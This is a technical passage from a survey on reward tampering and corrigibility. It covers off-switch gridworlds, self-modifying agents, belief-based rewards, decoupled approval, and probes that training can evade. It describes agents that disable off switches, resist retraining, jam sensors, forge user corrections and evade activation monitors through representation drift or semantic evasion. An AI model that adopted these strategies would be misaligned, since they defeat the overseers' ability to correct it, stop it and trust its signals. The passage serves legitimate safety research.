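Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value using whichever next action has the highest estimate, even if the agent never gets to take that next action. An interruption at the next step therefore doesn't lower the estimate for the current action. Sarsa instead uses a next action from the policy the agent is following. When a supervisor overrides that action, empirical Sarsa uses the override, while virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as if no one had intervened.

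Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the estimates that would be correct if there were no overrides, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. They compared these algorithms with Empirical Sarsa and with evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favor those with the highest total reward. In one small gridworld, a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In another, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random.

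| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved well in both cases. Those that ignored overrides accepted the supervisor's interruptions but damaged themselves, while those that accounted for overrides avoided the damage but resisted interruption. TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents present the same trade-off. A designer can sometimes avoid it by presenting the whisky's effect to the algorithm as part of how the world works and the supervisor's interruption as an override.

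Jan Leike and colleagues suggested that the difference depends on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or about another one (off-policy). But Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, behaves the same way as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Langlois and Everitt instead attribute the difference to the equation that an algorithm's estimates satisfy once learning has finished.

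Their framework also covers a supervisor who reads a network's hidden activations and lets it act only if they look acceptable. An algorithm that simply maximizes total reward may then favor networks whose activations look acceptable, regardless of how the networks behave. In theory, estimates of the kind Q-learning produces do not create this incentive.

Even so, Q-learning is only half of the remedy, because it ignores changes to later actions but still learns from whatever reward arrives. If a robot's reward is the first stored number and a swap raises that number, a robot using Q-learning will learn to favor the swap. To judge by its present reward function, the robot would have to use that function to recalculate the reward of later states.

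### Agents that choose imperfectly

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always takes the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it falls slightly short. They consider an agent whose choices cost it at most ε of expected value, measured from the start. By step t, its edits may have led to a policy whose expected future value is lower than the original policy's by as much as

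ε / γ^(t − 1),

up to the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ).

Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t − 1) × δ at the start. An agent that tolerates a loss of ε, measured at the start, can therefore accept an edit that will do enormous harm, as long as the harm comes late enough.

If γ = 0.9, the maximum value is 10. With ε = 0.01, a tenth of a percent of that maximum, the bound reaches 10 at step 67, and the theorem guarantees nothing after that. With γ = 0.99 and the same relative error, this happens at about step 690, so the guarantee lasts longer for an agent that gives more weight to the distant future.

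Other imperfections do less harm. If the agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, and this bound doesn't grow with time. The loss from slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong discount factor is also bounded over time. Such an agent makes the best choices by its own nearly correct standard, so it never accepts an edit that looks harmful by that standard.

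These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every imperfect agent to decline so badly. Their agent can make any edit at any time, and no one can correct it. By the agent's own discounted measure, the loss never exceeds ε, so its growth matters only to people who care about the later steps for their own sake. But designers often discount the future only to make planning manageable, and a trained agent will optimize imperfectly.

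### Edits that help now and hinder learning

An edit can also increase utility as the agent presently measures it and still leave the agent less able to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that make an edit whenever they can prove that it immediately increases utility on the evidence they have.

One of their examples is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. Raising the degree never makes the best fit to the current data worse, so the learner may keep raising it. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labels on 10 points, so a perfect fit to those points is no evidence that the learner will classify the next one correctly.

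The VC dimension of a set of rules measures its capacity. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a guarantee that it can learn from finite data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its edits has a bounded VC dimension.

This doesn't refute Schmidhuber, whose machine must prove that an edit is useful for its whole future, not just on present evidence. But it shows how much that requirement matters, because practical systems have only finite evidence. The agents proven to destroy their own ability to learn also have a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity. Without that reward, an agent could still destroy its ability to learn, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

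*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same researchers, applies this to correction. An agent that never had a motive to resist correction might still edit itself until human feedback barely changes it. If so, a TI-ignoring agent's indifference to correction would not be enough, because the correction also has to change the agent.

Their evidence for this is thin. They trained a simple classifier, without self-editing, either up to a fixed limit or well beyond it. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The same amount of corrective training then improved accuracy on held-out correction data by 0.50 percentage points in the classifier that stopped at the limit and by 0.44 points in the other. The reported spread in each figure was more than 0.3 points, several times the 0.06-point difference between them.

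As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose two gates that every edit must pass. The edit must reduce error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new rules must stay within a family whose capacity the designer capped in advance. With high probability, each accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least an amount τ, which limits the number of edits. An agent that starts with an error of 0.30 and could at best reach 0.10 can make at most 10 edits if τ is 0.02.

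The gates work only if the agent can't edit them, and an agent that maximizes utility may have a reason to loosen a gate that blocks an edit that would increase its utility. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the gates fixed, enforcing them from outside, or making every change to a gate pass the same capacity test, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of keeping the gates secure.

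## The view that reward should read the agent's beliefs about the world

An agent whose goal is about what a camera shows can still fake the image, even if it judges the future by that goal. Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box is to compute utility from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it has faked an image learns nothing from it, so its belief, and therefore its utility, stays the same.

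### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard takes the idea from his own motives. He can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from this belief that they are reasonably happy. If he watches a film in the evening, he sees and hears events that he knows aren't real, so his beliefs about the dogs don't change.

A model-based utility function works in two steps. In the first, the agent infers a model of the world from its history h of actions and observations. Each candidate model is a program q that can make random choices. The agent gives every program a prior probability that halves with each extra bit of length, multiplies this prior by the probability that the program would have produced the observations in h, and keeps the program with the highest product.

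In the second step, the agent computes utility from the model. The program has hidden variables, such as whether a door is locked, and the history usually leaves some doubt about them. Let z be one possible course of these hidden events. The utility of the history is then an average over all of them:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

For the robot that has to lock a door, the utility is 1 if the door is locked and 0 if it isn't, so the sum is the probability that the door is locked. If the robot tapes a picture of a locked door over its camera, the probability stays at 0.2, because the history also records the taping. Without that record of actions, the robot would mistake the picture for the real door.

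One of Hibbard's examples shows how much reward an agent can lose by deluding itself. A hidden switch takes a random position every four steps and stays there in between. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position, and it can overwrite its own view of the switch. If it keeps watching, it predicts three steps out of four correctly and has to guess the fourth, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5.

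Hibbard concludes that such agents keep observing because they need accurate estimates to obtain utility. He notes an exception in a world without randomness, where an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. It then has no reason to protect its ability to observe, though it also gains nothing from a delusion. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he answers that the real universe is random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. He acknowledges in the earlier paper that he gives examples but does not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

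The agent might also try to raise its belief by choosing what to look at. This can't work if the reward is linear in the belief, which means that it is an average of ordinary rewards for the possible states of the world, weighted by their probabilities. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) gives the formula

reward(belief) = Σ P(x) × r(x), summed over the possible states x.

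Suppose the robot can take a photograph that looks locked 90% of the time if the door is locked and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that the door is locked, it expects a locked-looking photograph with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. That photograph would raise its belief to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and an unlocked-looking one would lower it to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by each photograph's probability, is still 0.2. A robot that updates its beliefs correctly can therefore expect a higher reading only from actions that make the door more likely to be locked.

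### Utility that ignores the sensors

Everitt and Hutter turned Hibbard's argument into a short theorem. They divide the state of the world into two parts. One is the self-delusion d, a function that turns the reward the agent ought to receive into the reward its sensor reports. If the sensor works properly, d leaves every reward unchanged, but if the sensor is jammed, d might turn every reward into 1. The other part is the inner state š, which covers everything else, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard.

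A utility function depends only on the inner state if changing d alone never changes its value. Theorem 22 states that an agent with such a function values an action a at

V(a) = Σ B(š | a) × u(š), summed over the possible inner states,

where B(š | a) is the probability the agent gives to š after taking the action. The proof takes only a few lines. For any one inner state, the utility is the same under every possible d, so the probabilities of the different delusions add up and d disappears from the formula. Jamming the sensor then can't raise the value of an action unless it also changes the inner state.

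A slightly weaker condition gives nearly the same protection. If changing d can alter the utility by at most ε, jamming the sensor can add at most ε to what an honest agent would get from the same inner state. For example, if fooling the camera could raise the door robot's utility by at most 0.04, and taping up the picture reduces its utility by 0.05, the robot would be better off leaving the camera alone.

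Everitt and Hutter's Example 23 shows why the condition matters. Let u′ be a function that gives the proper reward for each state, and define the agent's utility as

u(s) = d(u′(s)).

This utility is a function of the state of the world, and an agent with an accurate model can evaluate it. But the agent gets the most utility in states where d turns everything into 1, so it will knowingly jam its sensor. Computing utility from a model of the world is therefore not enough. The utility must also ignore the part of the model that describes the agent's sensors.

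A designer who writes the utility function by hand can try to leave the sensors out of it. An agent that learns its utility function from rewards is harder to protect, because the function in Example 23 fits every reward the agent will ever receive, whether or not the sensor is accurate. Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to settle on much the same hypothesis. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions may have so little prior probability that they never give the agent enough reason to jam the sensor.

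Even if the designer rules out these functions, an agent that learns its goal can tamper with the evidence about that goal. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing and 1/3 to one that assigns 1 to losing. Both assign 0 to a neutral outcome. If the agent loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1, the evidence makes the agent certain that the second function is correct, so it expects a value of 1.

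As a remedy, Everitt and Hutter compare the reward the agent expects the sensor to report in a given state with the reward it would expect from the utility functions it considers likely. These predictions agree when the sensor is accurate but differ when it is jammed at 1. The agent may take only actions after which the predictions agree in every state that might result. The expected value of losing is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral outcome.

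In a toy test with 20 states, an ordinary reward learner always jammed its sensor to get the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent had only honest states to choose from. The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions, but the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

### The world and the record of it

Everitt and Hutter's "inner state" is the world as the agent models it, excluding the sensors, rather than something inside the agent. For the door robot, the inner state includes the door, while the internal state is the pair of numbers (0.2, 0.8) that stores the robot's belief about the door.

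Theorem 22 covers a robot that assigns utility 1 to a locked door and calculates expected utility from its own beliefs. If this robot swaps its stored numbers and keeps track of the new order, it still assigns the locked door a probability of 0.2, so it gains nothing. The theorem doesn't cover a reward function that returns whatever number is stored first. That reward depends on the storage order as well as the belief, much as the utility in Example 23 depends on the sensor as well as the proper reward. Swapping the numbers then corresponds to jamming the sensor.

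The distinction is easy to lose in practice because a reward function needs some way to read the agent's beliefs. Everitt and Hutter point out that the agent evaluates its utility function on its own representation of the world, and that this function may be very hard to write by hand if the representation is opaque, as in a neural network.

### When the encoding changes

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's proposal into "belief-based rewards," in which the reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input. Observations matter only because they keep the beliefs accurate. This removes the incentive to fake observations but makes the reward depend on how the agent encodes its beliefs.

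If the predictive model switches from storing a 90% belief as (0.9, 0.1) to storing it as (0.1, 0.9), a reward function that returns the first number starts to encourage the opposite behavior. One proposed solution extends current-reward-function optimization to the predictive model. The agent works out which belief states its present predictive model would produce from future events, and applies the reward function to those states.

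This fixes the problem in the door example. The table shows each action's net reward, first when the reward function uses whatever encoding is in place when the reward arrives, and then when it uses the present encoding.

| Action | Encoding in place at the time | Present encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lock the door | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Tape up the picture | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
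| Swap the stored numbers | 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 |

Locking the door is now the best choice. Both shortcuts are worse than doing nothing, whatever the robot believes about the door, because each reduces the reward and leaves the belief unchanged. The designer no longer needs a high penalty for swapping.

Judging by the present encoding creates the same choice as judging by the present reward function, because later versions of the agent may use another encoding. Suppose the next round of training will reverse the robot's storage order but not change the reward function. The door is still probably unlocked, so the retrained robot will store (0.8, 0.2), with "unlocked" first. It will leave the door unlocked because doing nothing will earn it 0.8, whereas locking the door would lower the first number to 0.1 and incur a penalty of 0.3.

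A TI-considering robot, which takes its later selves' goals into account, foresees this. Under its present encoding, it values a future with the training at 0.2 and a future without it at 0.6, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to prevent the training. This illustrates Claim 8 of Everitt and colleagues, that a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. The agent may then resist learning, even if the training would also make its beliefs more accurate. It could instead accept the new model and make sure the reward function changes to match.

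Hibbard describes a similar conflict. An agent's first model is only an approximation, so he wants the agent to recompute its model and its utility function as it gains experience. But an agent that maximizes its present utility function might remove these updates from its own program and so never correct its errors. One of his proposals divides the work between two programs. The first observes and builds a model without acting, until the designers judge the model good enough, and the second acts on a utility function derived from that model.

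A TI-ignoring robot plans as if it will use its present encoding to choose all its later actions. It expects to lock the door and earn 0.6 with or without the training, so it has no reason to prevent or encourage the training. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards lacks an instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. The designer must also make the agent assume that its later selves won't use changes in the model as evidence about the world.

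Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, which can affect the world only through the agent's actions. An engineer who inspects the robot's beliefs and intervenes when they look wrong breaks the second assumption, because the beliefs then affect the world without the robot acting on them. The agent could then have a reason to change its predictive model to influence the engineer.

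Under Claim 9, the incentive is gone but the damage still occurs. The TI-ignoring robot lets the training go ahead and then leaves the door unlocked, because the old reward function misreads its new beliefs. Someone still has to update the reward function to match changes in how the robot encodes its beliefs.

### Keeping the reader in step

A new model may divide up the world differently, which is harder to undo than swapping two numbers. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor it believes has four places. The agent then discovers that there are five. Its utility function assigns a value to each of the four old places, so the function is undefined for the new model.

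De Blanc translates each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applies the old utility function. A computer searches for the translation that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and the agent's observations. In the corridor, the search matched the two new ends to the old ends and divided the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

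The translation depends on how the states behave, not on their labels, so it would also undo a swap. It could go wrong if two states behaved as mirror images, because the reversed translation would fit equally well. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. He notes that a utility function defined on the agent's inputs would need no translation, since a new model doesn't change the inputs. He rejects this option because the agent may manipulate whatever produces the inputs.

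The more recent *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a neural network that pursues its own reward in a small simulated world where people need its help. A "care readout" of the network's hidden layer scores how acceptable each action is for the people affected, and a veto blocks actions that score too low. After each proposed training step, the procedure tries to fit a new readout to the changed layer. It accepts the step only if the new readout reproduces all the required judgments by a set margin and with weights of limited size.

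The limit on the weights matters when training brings two situations close together in the hidden layer. Suppose the readout is a weighted sum and must score a harmful and a harmless reply at least 0.2 apart. If their activations are only 0.01 apart, the weights need a total size of at least 20, so with a limit of 10 the procedure would reject the step. In one experiment, Balogh trained the network to bring such a pair of replies closer together. The protected networks still completed all 270 test conversations without a harmful word.

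This is good evidence that a reader can keep working after a representation changes, when someone knows every judgment it has to preserve. But Balogh's world for the proofs has only 27 kinds of situation, and most real tasks have no complete list of the judgments to preserve. The readout also limits what the network may do rather than rewarding it, so the experiment did not test whether a network would learn to seek high readings. Balogh has no general result on whether a network able to remove the mechanism would choose to keep it.

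### Misread beliefs

Even if the agent's beliefs are encoded in a stable way, the reward function has to interpret them correctly. Otherwise, Everitt and colleagues warn, the agent may be able to seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. They add that if an agent has no reason to tamper with its predictive model, the relation between the world and its beliefs stays stable, so its beliefs can be interpreted, at least in principle.

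Suppose the door robot's belief state records both whether the door is locked and whether its camera shows a locked door. In ordinary use the two nearly always agree, so a designer might mistakenly build a reader that responds to the belief about the camera. If the robot then tapes up the picture, it correctly believes that the camera shows a locked door and that the door is probably unlocked. The reader returns 0.9, and taping is worth 0.85 again, more than locking the door. The reward depends on the image again, although Claim 9 still holds because the robot has not deceived itself or changed its predictive model.

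In Hibbard's approach, the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function therefore starts as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and an algorithm must match that description to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that the algorithm can match.

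The agent may also be wrong about the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Hibbard argues that an agent with such a poor model will have worse problems than wireheading. This is fair for large mistakes, but a small error in how the agent represents the task could raise its reward without causing a failure the designer would notice.

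A trained agent may also have no separate predictive model to read. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent can't learn to pursue a wide enough range of goals without also learning how its environment works, and that this knowledge can be recovered from its policy. This makes it more likely that capable agents have something to read. But recovering a model from an agent's policy doesn't show how to find its current belief about one door in its activations.

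### Beliefs that leave out the task

A belief state can contain only what past observations and actions reveal. If a locked door looks and behaves the same to a robot as an unlocked one, the robot's beliefs cannot show whether the door is locked. Even when past observations do reveal the lock's state, training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent that state only if some possible future observation depends on it.

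The game with rocks and diamonds meets this condition. The agent begins with a clear view and can remove any fake diamonds it adds to it. Tracking the real diamonds therefore helps the agent's model predict what it will see, and Everitt and colleagues conclude that some belief-based reward would make the agent collect them. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the real diamonds would no longer affect what the agent could see.

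Reading beliefs also adds no information beyond the full history of observations and actions, so a reward function that reads that history could encourage any task that a belief-based one can. In the extreme case, it could reward only the exact sequence of actions that completes the task, although a designer who knew that sequence could program the agent to follow it. The belief state has the advantage of summarizing a long history and containing everything the agent uses to plan.

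Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the task is done, so that it gathers the missing evidence. Suppose the door robot gets a reward of 1 if its belief that the door is locked is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. Locking the door raises the belief only to 0.9, so the robot also has to try the handle. If trying the handle shows for certain whether the door is locked, the robot's expected reward is 0.9, before subtracting any penalties for its actions.

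Such a reward is no longer linear in the belief, so the robot can gain by choosing its evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 instead and the robot starts with a belief of 0.2. If it tries the handle, it learns the truth, and its expected reward is 0.2. If it chooses a vaguer test that raises its belief to exactly 0.5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise lowers it to 0, its expected reward is 0.4, though it has neither touched the lock nor misled itself. With a threshold of t and a belief p below it, the best test of this kind gives an expected reward of p / t. At a threshold of 0.95 that is only about 0.21, so the robot gains little by choosing a vague test over trying the handle.

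## The view that the path from agent to reading should be cut

An incentive requires a causal path from the agent's decision to its reward, so a designer can remove the incentive by cutting one link in that path. For example, an agent that judges the future by its present goal or encoding gains nothing from changing its later ones, because its actions can't affect the present one. The same is true when the reward depends on anything else the agent can't influence. Formal work cuts the path by changing what the reward depends on. In neural-network training, designers cut it by choosing which model's activations the probe reads and which effects of a weight change the training algorithm counts.

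### Learning a goal that the agent can't influence

Designers often train a reward function on a user's feedback and keep updating it. Everitt and colleagues treat the updates as a learning process that turns the user's data into a reward function. An agent that can influence this process may steer it toward an easier goal, so the researchers look for processes whose expected result doesn't depend on what the agent does.

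Direct learning is the design that treats the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed but unknown reward function. Its diagram has no arrow from the user's data to the reward. In the game with rocks and diamonds, if the user wants diamonds, rocks are worth −1 even to an agent with forged evidence that the user wants rocks. According to Claim 4, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. The claim requires the data to be private and uninformative, as Claim 2 requires of the reward function.

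The designer has to specify how the data relate to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relation from experience. Suppose the designer tells the agent that corrections are right 90% of the time, without accounting for forged ones. The agent then expects to learn as much from a correction it writes itself as from a real one. If visiting the user takes ten steps and forging a correction takes one, the agent will forge it and become 90% sure of whatever it wrote.

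A counterfactual reward function avoids this problem. The agent works out which reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and uses that function to judge what actually happens. Its reward no longer depends on how its real actions change its reward function. In the game, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Flipping the values on the special squares or avoiding the user doesn't change this counterfactual reward function. Claim 5 is that the only instrumental goal the agent may have for its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

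The agent still has to predict what would have happened under the safe policy. It can learn to do so only if users make corrections in the same way under that policy as they do in reality. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, a user who sees the agent about to break a window may change its instructions, but under the safe policy the agent would never have gone near the window.

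Both designs can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with an incentive to seek information. This is often desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The advantage of both designs is that the agent can plan for corrections it has not yet received, which a TI-ignoring agent can't do. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by making the agent ignore the effects of changes to the learning process itself. The agent then has no reason to resist if the learning process starts to cause trouble and the user replaces it with one that always returns the present reward function.

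If the door robot learned directly, its reward would depend on the door, and the first stored number would be evidence at most. The robot would then gain nothing by swapping the numbers. But it would need some other evidence about what its user wants, because it can't learn anything new by reading its own beliefs.

### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this approach to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means to an end. They call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example, and the computer that implements a reward function can be another.

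Their method removes the arrows into the delicate part from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world, which those actions affect. The agent then values an action by mixing two histories:

value of action a = expected reward if the agent takes a, while the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control the delicate part (Proposition 1).

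In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, whom the agent can push into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. A path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it expects no benefit from pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it could push the person by accident and then deliberately use the open path.

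The designer has to choose what happens to the delicate part by default. The most principled choice is to simulate a trusted policy, as a counterfactual reward function does. A simpler one is to hold the delicate part at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues classify current-reward-function optimization as an example of this. If the door robot's designer treats the storage order as delicate and holds it at its present value, the swap is again worth only 0.15.

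The main practical difficulty is that no experiment on the real system can measure these mixed values beyond a single step. The agent would have to take one action while the delicate part responded as if the agent had taken another. So the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions about how the world works.

Removing the incentive also makes the agent safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but survives careless handling. They tested their method on a simulated content recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate made those preferences change more slowly, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But the preferences still changed, even when the recommendations were random.

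This condition is hard to meet when the delicate part is a neural network's own representation. Training has to change the network's weights, and most changes to the weights also change some activations.

### Feedback on an action that the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method that cuts the link between the action an agent takes and the feedback on that action. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, taking its later consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the best-rated action at each step. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses only the supervisor's answer. If the action the agent carries out tampers with the feedback, it distorts the rating of the other action,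 which was drawn independently.

Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, working receives a rating of 1 and tampering receives 10, so training strengthens tampering. If the action the agent asks about is instead drawn independently of the action it takes, half of all ratings include the extra 10, whichever action they are for. Working then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering 0 + 5 = 5. The difference is 1, as it would be without tampering, so training strengthens working.

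The general proof has the same structure. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ(k) its true rating, c the amount that tampering adds, and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. The expected update to the policy is

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)],

where E is an average and ∇ gives the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. The last term splits into a product because the agent draws the two actions independently. E[∇ log π(k)] is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the agent can't make every action more likely at once. The tampering therefore drops out of the expected update (Proposition 7).

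This result concerns what training strengthens, so unlike most of the formal work, it applies to agents that don't plan. But it assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong for many real settings. For instance, an action could raise the rating only when the agent asks about that same action. The assumption probably fails for probe scores too, since a change in a network's representation can raise the scores of some texts and lower those of others.

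Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The table shows how often agents trained by policy gradient with each kind of approval tampered, and how many points they earned on the real task.

| Training signal | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
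|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which gives the agent no reason to plan for future chances to tamper. Independent draws reduced tampering to the level of an agent that could not gain from it. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector to ordinary rewards did not help, and the agent with this penalty tampered in 84% of episodes.

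A version of the algorithm based on Q-learning needs a correction because it updates its estimates more often for actions it queries more often. Without the correction, tampering rose from 12% to 19% of episodes, even with the same feedback.

The supervisor in these tests was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees, and training took about 100 million steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the claim about incentives than for the method's practicality.

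### The two terms of a probe penalty

A network trained against a probe can lower its penalty by changing what it writes or by changing how it represents what it writes. Fel and colleagues separate these effects in the gradient, the quantity that determines how training adjusts the weights. In simplified form, the penalty is an average over all the texts that the model might write:

penalty = Σ π(text) × ρ(s),

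where π(text) is the probability that the model writes the text, s is the probe score for that text, and ρ turns the score into a cost. With a live reader, π and s both depend on the model's weights. The product rule from calculus then gives two terms:

∇ penalty = E[ρ(s) × ∇ log π(text)] + E[ρ′(s) × ∇s].

Here ρ′ is the slope of ρ. Fel and colleagues score each token (a word or part of a word) and can give later tokens less weight, but the two terms remain.

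The left-hand term, or text term, makes high-scoring texts less likely. The other, the activation term, changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score. In training, the activation term corresponds to the path from the robot's decision through the storage order to its reward.

A score is attached if training gradients flow back through it into the activations, and detached if they don't. Detaching the score makes the training algorithm treat it as a constant, which removes the activation term. A score read from a frozen copy or a separate model has no activation term, because those activations don't depend on the weights being trained.

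| Reader | Text term | Activation term | Can the score of the same text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, attached | Yes | Yes | Yes, and training rewards it |
| Live, detached | Yes | No | Yes, as a by-product |
| Frozen copy | Yes | No | No |
| Separate model | Yes | No | No, unless someone retrains it |

A detached score is constant only while the algorithm computes a single update. The update then changes the weights, so the model produces new activations the next time it reads the same text. The resulting change in the text's score is called representation drift. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, the probe as it was before training lost much less accuracy with a detached score than with an attached one.

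A frozen copy prevents drift in the readings used for the reward, but it takes extra memory and computation. A reader outside the model also can't show how the model reaches its decisions. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening model's score depends on it. Cutting the path completely therefore works better for rules about what a model produces than for rules about what it relies on.

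### A model that can be honest or hack

A toy case shows what each term does. A model solves a problem either honestly, which pays 0.6, or with a hack, which pays 1 − s, where s is the probe score of the hack's text. At first s is 0.8 and the model hacks half the time. If q is the share of hacks, the average reward is

(1 − q) × 0.6 + q × (1 − s).

When the score is detached, s receives no gradient. The hack gets a reward of 0.2 and honesty gets 0.6, so training makes the hack rarer and honesty becomes the dominant behavior.

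With an attached score, training can also raise the average reward by lowering s. The slope of the average reward with respect to s is −q, so training lowers s at a rate of 0.5. Once s falls below 0.4, the hack earns a higher reward than honesty, and training reinforces it.

The outcome depends on whether the hack disappears before its score falls. Suppose the share of hacks is q = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)), where w is a single weight that starts at 0, and training adjusts s and w with the same step size. The share of hacks falls only from 50% to 49% before s reaches 0.4, then rises. If the step size for s were a hundred times smaller, the share would first fall to about 0.1%, and a real training run might end before the share rose again.

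The detached case looks safe because nothing else moves s. In a real network, though, the weights that determine how often the model hacks also help to produce the activations that the probe reads. Let the score share the weight w with the policy, so that

s = 0.8 + 0.5w.

The score is still detached, so training changes w only to make the behavior with the higher reward more common. The gradient for w is q × (1 − q) × (0.4 − s), which starts at 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers w to −0.1 and the share of hacks to 47.5%. It also lowers s to 0.75, although the gradient leaves out w's effect on s. When w reaches −0.8, s is 0.4 and the reward for hacking is 0.6, the same as for honesty. The gradient is then zero, so training stops changing w while the model still hacks 31% of the time.

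If the sign were reversed, making the hack rarer would raise the hack's score and help honest behavior prevail sooner. Detaching the score therefore removes the pressure to lower it, but changes to the shared weights can still move it in either direction.

A frozen reader would still score this text at 0.8, and training would eliminate the hack. But suppose the model can also write the hack in a different way, which the frozen reader scores at only 0.1. This version gets a reward of 0.9, so training strengthens it if the model ever tries it. Producing text that the probe would have scored wrongly even before training is called semantic evasion. No cut in the gradient prevents it, because it works through the text, and the designer wants to keep that path.

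Training against a frozen reader can also produce text that the reader scores correctly but nobody wants. In long runs by Fel and colleagues, a model trained against a frozen harmfulness reader answered harmful requests with rambling moral lectures.

### Reinforcement learning from feature rewards

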